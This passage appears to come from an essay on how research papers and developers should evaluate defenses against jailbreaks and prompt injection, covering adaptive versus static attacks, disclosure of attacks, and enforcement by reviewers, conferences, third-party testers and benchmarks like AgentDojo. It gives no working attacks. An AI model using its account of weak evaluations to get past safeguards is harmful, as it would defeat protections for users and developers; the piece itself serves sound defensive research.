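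Competition between papers is the harder problem. Suppose one team reports an attack success rate of 40 percent under an adaptive attack and another reports 2 percent under a static one. A hurried reviewer may prefer the second paper, even if its defense is worse. A team that adopts the norms before its rivals therefore takes a risk, so conferences have good reason to apply them to everyone at once. Until then, a team can protect itself by running the same adaptive attack on a rival defense.

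One objection to these norms is that published attacks help criminals. Nasr and colleagues reply that keeping their results secret would be more dangerous, because people would go on relying on defenses that don't work. This is convincing for a defense that exists only in a paper, but less so for a product like Model Armor, whose customers may be exposed until the company responds. The norms don't require authors to publish working attacks, though. Readers can judge a test from the type of attack, the attacker's access, the budget and the outcome, and a reviewer can see the rest in private. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers needn't share every detail of their safeguards with everyone, and sees value in publishing a redacted version of the case for those safeguards.

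**A required attack becomes a target.** Researchers could tune a defense to stop only the required attack, as they could with AutoAttack. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own attacks as a target, and Evertz and colleagues don't want their guidelines used as a fixed checklist.

A standard attack is still a useful minimum because it catches weak defenses and makes results comparable, but it isn't sufficient. Researchers would also need to test their defense against an attack designed for it, and ideally have it tested by outsiders whose methods they haven't seen. The outsiders' results would be harder to compare across papers, but the standard attack would already provide a comparison.

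### Who could enforce them

Reviewers can ask authors to follow these norms but can't do much testing themselves. They can check whether the defense was on during the attack, whether the attack works without it, and whether the attack success rate was still rising when the attack budget ran out. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation should consist of trying as hard as possible to break the defense and failing. A reviewer could therefore ask for a list of the attacks the authors tried, including early versions that got past the defense and led them to change its design.

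Conferences can require some of this. USENIX Security's rule on sharing artifacts is a start, but it covers only access to the materials. Most defense papers in Zhang's count appeared at AI conferences, so rules at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would matter more.

Artifact committees have the code and people willing to run it. Besides rerunning the paper's attacks, a committee could have a volunteer who has read the paper spend a day trying new ones. That would be too little testing to certify a defense as robust, but it might be enough to catch one that can be broken with a few dozen queries.

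Companies have the strongest attackers and the most realistic traffic, but they also have an interest in good results. The AI Security Institute therefore recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. It also wants developers to plan regular retests, since new jailbreaks appear after release, and to explain in writing why the evidence as a whole is sufficient. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a template for developers. The institute's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, includes an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

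The guidance only encourages developers to do these things, and it counts static tests on existing datasets as one kind of evidence, alongside human and automated attacks. A developer could nominally satisfy it with only the easiest kind, unless whoever reviews the case objects.

Outside testers can also have conflicts of interest, since some sell defenses or work for AI developers. Disclosing these conflicts helps, as does using more than one group of testers with different interests.

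Benchmark maintainers may have the easiest job, because most authors run whatever attacks a benchmark supplies. If AgentDojo included an adaptive attack and reported its result next to the static attack's, authors would have to omit it deliberately. A leaderboard like RobustBench would go further, but for agents its maintainers would have to pay for many thousands of runs per defense and repeat them whenever a much stronger attacking model came out.
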